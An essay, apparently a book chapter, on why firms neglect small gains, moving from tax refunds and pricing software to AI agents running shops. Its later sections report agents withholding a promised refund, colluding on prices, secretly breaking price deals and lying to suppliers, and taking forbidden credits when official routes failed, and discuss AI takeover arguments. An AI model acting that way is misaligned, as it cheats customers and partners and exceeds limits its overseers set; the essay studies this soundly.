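Until Congress changed the law in 2017, an American corporation that made a loss could usually deduct it from its profits of the previous two years and get back some of the tax it had paid on them, or save the loss to deduct from future profits. Suppose a company loses $100,000 after two profitable years, and the tax rate is 35 per cent. It can get a $35,000 refund now. If it waits, it gets nothing if it closes before making another profit. If it next makes a profit in two years, the $35,000 it saves then is worth about $30,600 today at 7 per cent interest.

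Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, examined 1.2 million cases between 1998 and 2011 in which a corporation could have claimed a refund of at least $1,000. Corporations claimed the refund in only 37 per cent of these cases. They were eligible for $357 billion in refunds and claimed $187 billion.

The missing $170 billion overstates what firms gave up, because they could still deduct their losses later. Zwick took corporations that made losses between 1998 and 2002, followed them for ten years, and found that 79 per cent would have done better to take the refund. For those that waited, the later deductions were typically worth about 68 per cent as much as the refund. Waiting therefore meant giving up roughly $1,800 on the median refund of about $5,700, while Zwick estimated that filing a claim typically cost about $350.

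A fixed cost of filing would discourage small firms most, and they did claim refunds less often. In the smallest tenth of firms, 65 per cent of refunds worth claiming went unclaimed. The figure fell to about 25 per cent for firms larger than nine-tenths of the sample, but rose to 43 per cent for the very largest. Some big companies did claim large refunds. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, collected $130 million in 2010, according to Chicago Booth.

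The largest firms probably had better reasons not to claim their refunds. A claim could reduce tax credits they had used in earlier years, or complicate an audit already under way. Zwick's estimates of the refunds don't adjust for those credits or for a separate minimum tax, and the largest 2 per cent of firms accounted for 84 per cent of the money. The total amount left unclaimed is therefore much less certain than the number of firms that didn't claim.

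Many smaller firms seem not to have known that they had a choice. A company that wanted to give up its refund was supposed to tick a box on its tax return, but only 30 per cent of the firms that didn't claim one had ticked it. Most firms relied on outside accountants, and some accountants were much better at claiming refunds than others. When a firm switched from an unlicensed preparer to a certified public accountant, it became 6.8 percentage points more likely to claim.

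A new manager might have hired a better tax preparer and also started claiming refunds, which would make the preparer look responsible. Zwick therefore looked separately at 4,912 cases in which a firm changed preparers when the old one died or moved at least 75 miles away, and found similar results.

The preparers had little to gain from a refund because federal rules forbade them to charge a percentage of it. Their position was similar to that of the Sialkot cutters, who earned nothing for saving material, though a preparer who billed by the hour could charge for the extra work. Some may also have worried that a claim would attract an audit.

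Congress brought these refunds back in 2020, during the pandemic, and official forecasters expected them to total about $80 billion. The Tax Foundation reported that corporate refunds had risen by only about $5 billion by the end of September. This is weaker evidence than Zwick's that firms neglect to claim refunds, because the count was early and backlogs at the tax authority had delayed some payments.

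### Taxes that firms could avoid

Economists have also wondered why many companies don't do more to reduce their taxes, by legal or doubtful means. In 2008, Scott Dyreng and colleagues found that about a quarter of the large companies they followed had paid less than 20 per cent of their profits in tax over ten years, while the average was about 30 per cent. Industry explains some of the difference, but some companies also work harder at tax planning than others.

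The usual penalties for tax avoidance don't seem large enough to deter firms. Suppose a scheme would save a company $10 million in tax, and there is a one-in-five chance that the tax authority will reject it. If it is rejected, the company owes the original $10 million plus a 20 per cent penalty of $2 million. With a four-in-five chance of saving $10 million and a one-in-five chance of losing $2 million, the scheme is worth $7.6 million on average, before interest and advisers' fees.

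Reputation may account for some of the restraint. John Graham and colleagues surveyed nearly 600 corporate tax executives and reported in 2014 that 69 per cent considered reputation an important reason for turning down a tax-planning strategy. But executives may prefer citing reputation to saying they hadn't thought of the strategy. Zwick cites a study by John Gallemore and Eva Labro that found less tax planning at public companies with poorer internal information, which suggests that some companies don't know enough to do it well.

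### Managers who build too much

Firms can also pursue resources too eagerly. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) describes managers who held on to money that their shareholders could have used better. It defines free cash flow as the cash left over after a firm has paid for every project worth doing. A profit-maximizing firm would return this money to its owners. But a manager who pays it out has less to control and may have to ask investors for money later, when they can examine her plans.

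Managers also benefit from growth in other ways. Jensen points out that their pay tends to rise with sales, and that firms often reward middle managers with promotions, which require new positions. This can lead to waste. Suppose the manager in the earlier model, who keeps 1 per cent of any gain or loss, can spend $100 million of the firm's cash on a project that will return only $80 million. Her share of the $20 million loss is $200,000. If running a larger firm is worth $500,000 to her in pay and status, she will go ahead. The same small share that leads her to ignore a $400,000 saving would lead her to accept any loss below $50 million for that benefit.

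Jensen's main example is the American oil industry. Oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, which brought the companies huge amounts of cash. But customers began to use less oil and drilling became more expensive, so the industry needed to shrink. Instead, it kept spending heavily on exploration. Estimates of the value of its discoveries ranged from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. The companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen counts such purchases among the least successful of the decade, though he attributes the poor results partly to bad luck.

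Investors seem to have noticed that oil companies were spending too much on exploration. When an oil company announced that it would spend more on exploration, its share price tended to fall, while other industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment. Phillips and Unocal cut their spending and returned cash to shareholders under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. Shareholders in the three companies gained between 20 and 35 per cent.

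Some of the excess drilling may have been an honest mistake, since the companies at first expected oil prices to keep rising. Bertrand and Mullainathan's findings suggest that the average manager prefers a quiet life to building an empire. But Jensen notes that cutting back threatens people's careers, so for an oil manager with plenty of cash, continuing to drill may have been the easier choice.

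Jensen proposed debt as a remedy. If a firm with $100 million a year in free cash flow borrows $800 million at 10 per cent and gives the money to its shareholders, it must pay $80 million a year in interest, leaving its managers only $20 million to spend as they like. Managers can cut a dividend, but if they miss an interest payment, the lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court. Share prices generally rose when firms replaced shares with debt and fell when they replaced debt with shares. Tax savings on interest explain some of this, though Jensen found gains even in exchanges with no tax advantage.

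Holding cash is not always wasteful, because a larger reserve makes a firm more likely to survive, as in Dutta and Radner's model. A manager whose career depends on the firm may therefore want to hold more than the owners do. Jensen cites a study of 12 large companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were trying to maximize "the aggregate purchasing power available to management" rather than the value of the firm. Their goal resembles that of an agent that seeks resources for whatever it may want to do later.

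Managers may have less freedom now. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) credits Jensen with helping to make the governance of American firms more efficient.

### Law, reputation and who gains

Law and reputation explain only part of this pattern. They probably discourage aggressive tax schemes, and fear of a backlash may keep some companies from spending heavily on elections. But most PACs stayed far below the legal limit on contributions, and the evidence on votes suggests that many companies were right to expect little from giving more. Most eligible firms also didn't claim a refund, even though doing so was legal and unlikely to embarrass them.

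Who stood to gain explains more. The oil managers controlled the cash they kept, while an accountant who overlooked a refund lost almost nothing. Owners who ran their own small firms would have gained from the refund, but they often relied on their accountants to tell them about it.

The law also affects who gains. It kept corporate money out of PACs, so managers had to pay for contributions themselves even though shareholders received most of the benefit, and it barred tax preparers from taking a share of the refunds they obtained. Companies could still pursue these gains, but the rules weakened the motive of the people who would have had to pursue them. A preparer would probably have remembered to file the form if he could have kept a tenth of a $100,000 refund, which would have paid him $10,000 for what was usually a day or two of work.

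## Pricing software and AI agents that run businesses

A program could check every client's tax return for a missed refund in seconds. If noticing a gain and acting on it took almost no time or money, firms should act on much smaller gains than they do now. Companies with popular websites were among the first to come close to this, because they can change a page cheaply and record what each visitor does next.

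### Testing small changes on millions of people

These companies rely on online controlled experiments, also called A/B tests, which Kohavi and Longbotham (2023) explain in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*. The company randomly splits its visitors into two groups, or arms, and shows one arm the existing page and the other a changed version. Each visitor sees the same version on later visits. The company then compares what the two arms did. Both arms visit during the same weeks, so a holiday or a rival's sale affects them equally.

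Luck also makes the arms differ. Suppose 5 per cent of visitors buy something. If two arms of 10,000 visitors see exactly the same page, one could easily have 480 buyers and the other 520. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, give a rule for how many visitors a company needs to distinguish a real effect from luck:

**visitors needed in each arm ≈ 16σ²/δ²**

Here δ is the smallest difference the company wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome it measures, which describes how much visitors vary. The rule assumes that the company accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of δ.

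The 16 comes from those two percentages. With *n* visitors in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/*n*). To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, the company counts a difference as real only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A real effect of 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.84 above that threshold, will exceed it 80 per cent of the time. Solving δ = 2.8σ√(2/*n*) for *n* gives 15.7σ²/δ², which statisticians round to 16.

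A purchase either happens or doesn't, so σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the purchase rate. When *p* is 5 per cent, σ² is 0.0475. To detect a rise from 5.00 to 5.05 per cent, the company needs 16 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0005², or about 3 million visitors in each arm.

| Rise in purchase rate | Visitors needed in each arm |
|---|---|
| 5.00% to 5.50% | 30,400 |
| 5.00% to 5.25% | 121,600 |
| 5.00% to 5.10% | 760,000 |
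| 5.00% to 5.05% | 3.04 million |
| 5.00% to 5.005% | 304 million |

A site with 6 million visitors a month can detect the rise to 5.05 per cent in about a month. If each purchase earns $10, the rise brings in an extra $30,000 a month. A shop with 60,000 visitors a month would need more than eight years to detect the same rise, which would bring in an extra $300 a month.

Fine-tuning a price this way is even harder. Profit is so flat near its peak that each time a firm halves its pricing error, it needs sixteen times as many customers to detect the remaining gain. A firm can partly avoid this problem by testing prices that are far apart and fitting a curve between them, if it trusts the curve.

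Kohavi and colleagues, who have reviewed thousands of experiments, report that changes to a website typically improve results by less than 1 per cent and rarely by more than 2 or 3. They were therefore sceptical when a marketing journal reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of a site's buttons had raised clicks by 55 per cent in a test of 919 visits. They repeated the test on three websites, each with about 2 million users or more, and found increases of 0.16, 0.29 and 0.73 per cent, none of them statistically significant. On the site of a Norwegian home-improvement chain, which showed each version to 1.1 million people, 5.43 per cent of those who saw square buttons put something in their basket, compared with 5.45 per cent of those who saw rounded ones. A reliable test of such a small difference would have needed roughly 30 million people per version, so the chain still doesn't know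 whether the shape of its buttons loses it money.

### What Bing found, and what it had missed

Microsoft now runs about 100,000 of these tests a year, according to Kohavi and colleagues. One of its best-known results came from its search engine, Bing, in 2012. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a handbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, describes how an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below. Managers gave the idea low priority, and it waited more than six months until a developer noticed how easy it was to program and tried it.

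Within hours, an alert warned that the new version was making suspiciously large amounts of money, which usually means a bug, but there was none. The change had taken one engineer a few days, and it raised revenue by 12 per cent, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Bing already had a system that could easily measure the gain, but someone still had to decide to test the idea, and nobody had thought it promising.

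People at these companies are generally poor at guessing which ideas will work. Only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve, and the handbook gives a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent for Bing and Google. Cheap tests help partly because they let an employee show that a manager guessed wrong. At Amazon, Greg Linden built a prototype that recommended products based on what was in a customer's basket. A senior vice-president thought it would distract people from paying and forbade him to continue. Linden tested it anyway, and it won by so much that Amazon launched it quickly.

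Most successful changes are much smaller than these. Kohavi and colleagues report that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search over a year and a half raised the booking rate by 6 per cent in total, and that the average successful experiment raised it by 0.3 per cent. Bing employed several hundred people to improve a single measure of search relevance by 2 per cent a year. If a team tests 1,000 useless changes, about 25 will look like significant improvements by luck, so Bing repeated each successful experiment and counted only the second result towards the 2 per cent.

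Some of these gains were tiny in percentage terms but still worth pursuing. Bing's engineers calculated that making its pages load 10 milliseconds faster would earn enough to pay an engineer for a year. By 2015 Bing's revenue had grown so much that 4 milliseconds were enough. A company of Bing's size may therefore pursue a gain of 0.01 per cent that a smaller one would rightly ignore.

Bing also gave up some revenue on purpose. When it tested extra links inside advertisements, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and users had a worse experience. Kohavi and Longbotham report that even when Bing showed fewer advertisements to make up for the space, the links added tens of millions of dollars a year with no overall harm to users. Bing judges changes by a combined score that includes how often people come back, because a page full of advertisements would earn more this week but drive users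 away later. Giving up some immediate gains to avoid later losses is compatible with maximizing profit. A program instructed to raise only this week's revenue would have no reason to give up those gains.

### Petrol stations that let software set the price

Pricing software can act on the results of a test without waiting for a manager to read them. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes programs that learn from past prices, sales, costs and rivals' prices, then set new prices and learn from what happens. Their developers claim that most customers let the programs run without human intervention.

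Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. The office shares the prices with apps that help drivers find cheap fuel, so rival stations can see them too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses these records to study what happened after pricing software became widely available in 2017.

No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly started behaving as if they had. They used four signs:

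- how many times a day a station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to a rival's change
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming common.

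Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an energetic manager might both buy the software and raise a station's earnings in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore based their estimate on the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. A brand's headquarters can make adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its decision probably has little to do with the circumstances of any one of them. They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price, by about 15 per cent.

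The effect of adoption depended on local competition. Adoption did not raise margins at stations with no competitor nearby. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in areas where none did.

The pattern suggests that the software raised margins mostly by changing how stations competed. If it had mainly corrected their pricing mistakes, it should have helped stations without rivals as well. However, those stations may already have been near the flat top of their profit curve, and because the study measured margins, it could have missed a gain in litres sold.

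An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that in areas with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both adopted pricing software. Each station also became more likely to match its rival's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match price rises. Assad and colleagues think the programs learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable.

Suppose two stations charge the same high price, and each earns €100 an hour. If one cuts its price, it earns €180 an hour until the other matches it, after which each earns €60. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the first station gains €800, so the cut is profitable if prices go back up within 20 hours of the response. If the rival's software responds in six minutes, the gain is only €8, and 12 minutes of low prices wipe it out. Each station's software detects every chance to undercut the other, but neither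 station does so because the other would respond too quickly for the cut to be profitable. Prices would be just as high if people set them and ignored undercutting out of habit, so an outsider could mistake the software's calculated decision for neglect.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Assad and colleagues inferred adoption instead of observing it. Their 2021 draft, which used only three signs of adoption, counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters and put the average rise in margins at 9 per cent. In both versions, however, margins rise by almost 40 per cent when all the stations in a small market adopt. Assad and colleagues also say they know of no direct evidence that any company did anything anticompetitive. In most markets, a firm cannot see all its rivals' prices in real time, so software might learn to price differently there.

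Many firms also still change their prices slowly, even online. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, compares online retailers that sell the same products. A firm that could change its prices only once a day charged 10 per cent more than the firm with the fastest software, and firms that changed them once a week charged about 30 per cent more. These slower firms may be passing up profit, as food chains perhaps do when they charge one price in every store. But a slow firm may have little to gain from cutting its price if a faster rival will respond at once.

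### An AI agent in charge of a shop

Pricing software only sets prices. An agent built on a large language model can also choose suppliers, order stock and bargain with customers, so it has many more small gains to find or miss.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, put an agent in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. For about a month the agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock and what to charge. According to its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, it owned a vending machine, its task was to "generate profits", and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

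The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* attributes Claudius's losses to below-cost sales and discounts. Anthropic says its employees goaded the agent into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Discounts can take much of a small shop's profit. If a can costs $2 and sells for $3, a 25 per cent discount cuts the profit from $1 to 25 cents.

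Claudius also passed up profitable offers from customers. One customer was willing to pay $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost about $15 online. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. The gain of about $85 was large for such a shop and would have taken one order, and Claudius hadn't overlooked the offer, since it replied. The usual reasons why firms miss gains therefore don't fit this case well. The model may have treated the message as a request that needed a polite reply, as a chat assistant would. Its training to be helpful could also explain why it gave discounts so easily.

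For a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs then used a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Seymour Cash set business goals and approved strategies, and that the shop became profitable, with few loss-making weeks. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the new model was introduced at the same time as new instructions, tools and roles, so the results don't show how much any one of them helped.

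### A simulated vending machine

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation, where it can give many models the same business to run. The original version, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), had an agent run one vending machine. Each task was simple, but agents often did worse as a run went on. Backlund and Petersson warned that these skills could also be dangerous, because running the machine involves acquiring capital and managing resources. Bostrom's list of convergent means also includes resources.

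The current version lasts a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it includes dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. An agent's score is the money it has at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* adds that the instructions stress maximizing profit, and that an agent pays $100 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) it writes. An agent that writes 30,000 tokens while deciding whether to pay a $3 refund therefore spends as much on the decision as the refund would cost.

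Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. The table compares that figure with five models' average balances, as listed in *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

| Model | Average balance after a simulated year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $7,204 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | $6,144 | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $5,940 | 9.4% |
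| GLM-5.1 | $5,634 | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 8.7% |

The $63,000 is an estimate, not a result people achieved in the simulation, so the true gap could be smaller. Even if a good human strategy made only half as much, every model in the table would have missed most of the profit.

Some agents nevertheless pursued very small gains. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund of a few dollars for an expired item and then decided not to send it, reasoning that every dollar counted. The refund was less than 0.1 per cent of what the model earned in an average run.

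An agent that keeps a few dollars it owes while missing many thousands is most likely acting on the gains that come to its attention, not working through every available one. A customer who wants a refund sends an email and names a sum, but nobody emails to point out that a different product or a higher price would earn more. Similarly, the bagel seller could learn about his quantities from his leftovers, but not about his prices. Keeping the refund was also unusually easy, because the agent only had to do nothing. A person running a real machine might have weighed the dishonesty, or the chance of an angry review, against the few dollars.

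### Agents that agree on prices and then cut them

In another version of the test, several agents each run a machine and compete for the same customers. Andon Labs released results for three models in the summer of 2026. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran machines on the same San Francisco street for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. When they learned they would be competing, they began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

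Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in the vending machine simulation, $11,182. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that the model broke 11 price agreements, far more than the other models did, by pretending to cooperate while secretly lowering its prices. It also lied to suppliers.

These agents behaved differently from the German pricing software, which seems to have kept prices high by matching every cut. The difference may come from how quickly rivals respond. A machine whose rivals take days to discover a secret price cut can profit from it in the meantime, like the petrol station whose rival took ten hours to respond. The simulation also ends after a year, so an agent has less and less reason to protect an agreement as the end approaches.

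The broken agreements are weaker evidence about small margins than the unpaid refund, because a price cut can raise profit a lot. Suppose three machines agree to charge $2.50 for a can that costs $1, and each sells 20 a day for a profit of $30. If one secretly charges $2.40 and attracts ten of its rivals' customers, it earns $42, or 40 per cent more. Most firms would notice that gain, though many would pass it up because fixing prices is illegal and lying to business partners is risky.

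### Do newer models take more of the small gains?

Newer models generally make more money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the office shop in 2025, and Claude Opus 5 averaged more than $11,000 in the simulation a year later. The comparison is rough because only the office shop was real, and because competition changes how much a machine can earn. One exception to the trend is GPT-5.4, which came out shortly after Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made about $1,000 less.

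The reports also suggest a change in which gains the models take. Claude Sonnet 3.7, running an office shop, gave away discounts and ignored an offer worth $85, while Claude Opus 4.6, in a simulation, withheld a refund of a few dollars. This comparison doesn't establish that more capable agents act on smaller advantages, because the two agents had different instructions and settings. Sonnet 3.7 had to generate profits, serve real colleagues and avoid bankruptcy, while Opus 4.6 was instructed to focus on maximizing profit and had no real customers. An agent that treats the simulation as a game may also take gains that it would refuse in a real shop. In addition, Andon Labs publicizes striking incidents, which do not show how often an agent paid refunds routinely.

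Final balances can't show whether a model acts on small advantages, because it could raise its balance by finding one large gain or a thousand small ones. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark for agents that run vending machines, makes a similar criticism of tests that look only at the outcome, and notes that some recent evaluations trace gains and losses to particular actions. A more direct test would include gains of known sizes. Simulated customers could ask for refunds of $1, $10 and $100, and researchers could record how often each model withheld them. They could then repeat the runs with instructions to run the shop well that don't mention maximizing anything. If newer models withheld more of the $1 refunds under both sets of instructions, that would be good evidence that capability itself makes agents act on smaller advantages.

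## Which lessons carry over from firms to AI agents

Refund tests of this kind could show what current AI agents do with small advantages, but not what much more capable agents would do. People who argue about those more capable agents therefore often rely on comparisons, commonly to corporations.

### An argument that also applies to corporations

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) breaks the usual argument for an AI catastrophe into three steps. First, people will build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful. Second, most of those goals will be terrible for humanity, because nobody knows how to specify a good one exactly. Third, if AI systems are much more capable than people, they will be able to take control of the future.

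Grace then applies the same argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from everyone else's, and they can do things that no individual can. A company that cares only about revenue might serve its customers for years and then use its influence to harm them. By the same reasoning, corporations should be expected to take control of the future and ruin it. Grace agrees that corporations cause real problems, but people don't generally consider those problems a threat to human existence, so she concludes that the argument proves too much. Someone might answer that corporations are less dangerous because they are not smart or coherent enough, or because the people in them hold them back. Grace says the original argument would then have to include those differences.

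Some people find the comparison misleading, partly because a corporation is far better than any individual only at work it can divide, such as designing an airliner. If Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it would not have played much better than its strongest player. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, whose players cooperated over the internet.

Adding people does little to improve a company's best idea. Suppose each person's idea scores 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the company always picks the best one. The best idea's expected score is about 131 with 10 people and 165 with 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in staff adds only 34 points. Even that is generous, because it assumes that colleagues think independently and that somebody recognizes the best idea. Bing's managers, for example, gave the headline change low priority for months.

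Outsiders can also often see a better strategy than the one a corporation is following, as Hortaçsu and Puller did when they worked out how TXU should have bid. And corporations consist of people with their own interests. A company might gain from the murder of a rival's chief executive, but whoever arranged it would risk prison and get only part of the benefit. Partly for these reasons, corporations pursue Bostrom's convergent means only some of the time. Some fight hard to survive, while executives at others do little as competitors overtake them.

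This reply answers Grace's challenge, but it depends on several new claims about AI. Software plainly works faster than a committee, and people can copy it cheaply. It is harder to show that a capable agent will have one goal and look for every way to advance it.

Grace gives a reason to doubt that AI agents will act on small advantages. Always choosing the best possible action would take more computation than any physical system can do, so real agents only approximate it, some much more loosely than others. She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would keep the house tidy without ever looking for a new way to do so. Buyers may even prefer such systems if strict maximizers tend to do things their users didn't want, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules. But Grace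 notes that buyers would still tolerate more goal-directedness than is good for society, since other people would suffer some of the harm.

Grace also asks how often taking over the universe would be worth the trouble. She would like good romance, and controlling the universe would presumably help, but a takeover would be far too much trouble for that. Thorstad makes a related point with his example of the unrobbed bank: an agent with several goals does not pursue one of them regardless of what it must sacrifice. Taking over might be much easier for a superhuman AI than for Grace. Whether it would be easy enough to be the best plan for most goals depends, as she says, on the quantities involved.

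### What research on agency problems implies

Economists have a large body of theory about people who hire capable agents with different goals. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson applied it to a scenario by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In Christiano's scenario, AI systems become very good at pursuing whatever is easy to measure, such as profit, and people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards things that are hard to measure. Systems that seek influence spread, and eventually an automated company might run off with the money.

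Hanson's reply relies on agency rent, the extra income an agent can earn because its employer can't see everything it knows and does. He thinks rents plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If agents create $1 million of value and keep 5 per cent as rent, their employer gets $950,000. If more capable agents create $10 million and still keep 5 per cent, the employer gets $9.5 million. In Hanson's reading, Christiano's scenario requires the losses to grow so fast that the employer ends up worse off than before. Hanson knows of no support for this in the literature, even though its models usually assume perfectly rational agents. He suggests that a twelve-year-old who inherits a kingdom is probably not worse off for choosing a cleverer adviser. He leaves open the possibility that AI is different, but thinks those who say so need to argue for it.

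Critics replied that the models assume away much of what is in dispute. In most of them, the employer knows every action the agent could take, and courts enforce the contract. Models in which a perfectly rational agent can only work or shirk are little help in predicting what an agent would do if it might think of a third option. Child rulers are not a reassuring example either. Edward V of England was twelve when he inherited the throne in 1483, and his protector soon took it from him, became Richard III and probably had him killed. But advisers have overthrown adult rulers too, so cases like his don't show that a wide gap in ability makes betrayal more likely.

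Christiano worried that AI systems would earn ordinary rents, not unusually large ones, and use them to gain influence. If AI agents acquired 1 per cent of the wealth in human hands every year and never gave any back, while all wealth grew at the same rate, they would own half of all wealth after 69 years. People might be richer than ever by then, but they would have a shrinking share of control over the future.

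Other researchers think agency theory is the right starting point for AI. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) draws on both the economics of agency and the law that governs human agents. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for this approach because AI agents have private information and can acquire goals of their own. An earlier version of Kolt's article (2025) cites a finding that counts against Hanson's suggestion that smarter agents are no more troublesome. In 2022 Alexander Pan and colleagues reported that when a reward only roughly matches what the designer wants, more capable agents often earn more of the reward while doing worse at the real task.

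Agency theory is most useful for identifying what makes delegation harder. Hanson's list includes hidden actions, agents that are hard to replace, and agents that can easily coordinate. An owner can replace one copy of an AI model with another, which should keep rents down, but copies may also coordinate more easily, which should push rents up. The size of the rent depends on such details, so agency research can't settle the dispute by itself.

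### Ten models and a useful shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how AI agents respond when breaking a rule would help them. Ten models were given seven realistic tasks on a simulated computer system. In one task, a team was short of the credits it needed to keep its cloud services running at full speed. The agent could follow the official procedure, which was to reduce the services' usage and request an extension, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model attempted each task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for 1,680 runs in total.

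| Conditions | Agent took the shortcut (out of 210 runs) |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official procedure works | 4 |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but the task is critical | 4 |
| Same, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut; official procedure is blocked | 37 |

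When the official procedure worked, agents gained little from the shortcut, because they could finish the task without it and nearly always did. When the researchers blocked the official procedure, the shortcut helped a lot, and agents took it about nine times as often. Describing the task as critical had no effect. That makes sense if agents weigh the gain from the shortcut against the rule, since a shortcut that barely improves the chance of success is worth little even when success is worth a lot. But with only four cases in each row, the test could have missed a modest effect.

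Agents still refused the forbidden shortcut in 173 of the 210 blocked runs. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 shortcuts in the experiment, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. The tasks were short, and nobody outside the simulation could be harmed. A few models wrote that they might be in a test, and others may have suspected it without saying so. The experiment recorded behaviour, so it can't show that the agents calculated anything.

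### Which causes of neglect would remain

Firms ignore small gains for several reasons, and each has some counterpart in an AI agent.

| Cause of neglect in firms | Counterpart in an AI agent | Would it remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payoffs | Choices that are already close to the best one | Yes, but the agent may act anyway |
| Targets | A habit of stopping, or an instruction to stop, when a result is good enough | Depends on training and instructions |
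| Managers' private costs | Computing time | Mostly weakens |
| Missing feedback | No record of what untried options would have earned | Weakens if copies share data |
| Fixed cost of optimizing | Building and checking a method once, then copying it | Weakens sharply |
| Competing aims | Rules and other values that the agent learned | Depends on training |
| Resistance from others | Monitoring, rivals, courts and shutdown | Remains while others are strong enough |

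The profit curve is flat near its peak for mathematical reasons, so it stays flat however intelligent the decision maker is. But a decision maker has reason to ignore a small gain only if acting on it takes effort or money. An agent that could change a price with almost no effort or expense would correct even tiny errors. Those corrections would add almost nothing to profit, so for pricing it hardly matters whether agents act on small margins. Unused resources matter more, because an agent short of computing time loses a useful amount when it leaves available time unused.

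Targets are easier to change in software than in people. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (2025) describes a system in which a language model speeds up programs by reorganizing their loops. The model was told to stop when it saw no more promising changes, but it often stopped too soon, either after several failures or after one large improvement, much as the bakery owner stopped looking once her profit passed its target. The system could simply prompt the model to continue. Training can also change when a model stops. *CaRT* (2025) presents a method for teaching models to recognize when they have enough information to answer.

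Agents in the shortcut experiment also seemed to search as Cyert and March's firms did, starting with the usual routine and looking further only when it failed. In 74 of the 83 clear cases that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed, the agent had tried the official procedure first. But a target doesn't always make an agent stop, as Bostrom's paperclip counter illustrates.

Managers ignore gains partly because pursuing them means awkward conversations and working evenings. An AI agent gives up no free time, but it does use computing time, and whether it economizes on that depends on whether its instructions or training take the expense into account. A manager also keeps only a small share of what she earns for the firm. For an AI agent, the similar issue is how closely its goal matches its owner's. An agent that scores well regardless of its owner's profit is like the Sialkot cutters,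 who gained nothing by saving leather.

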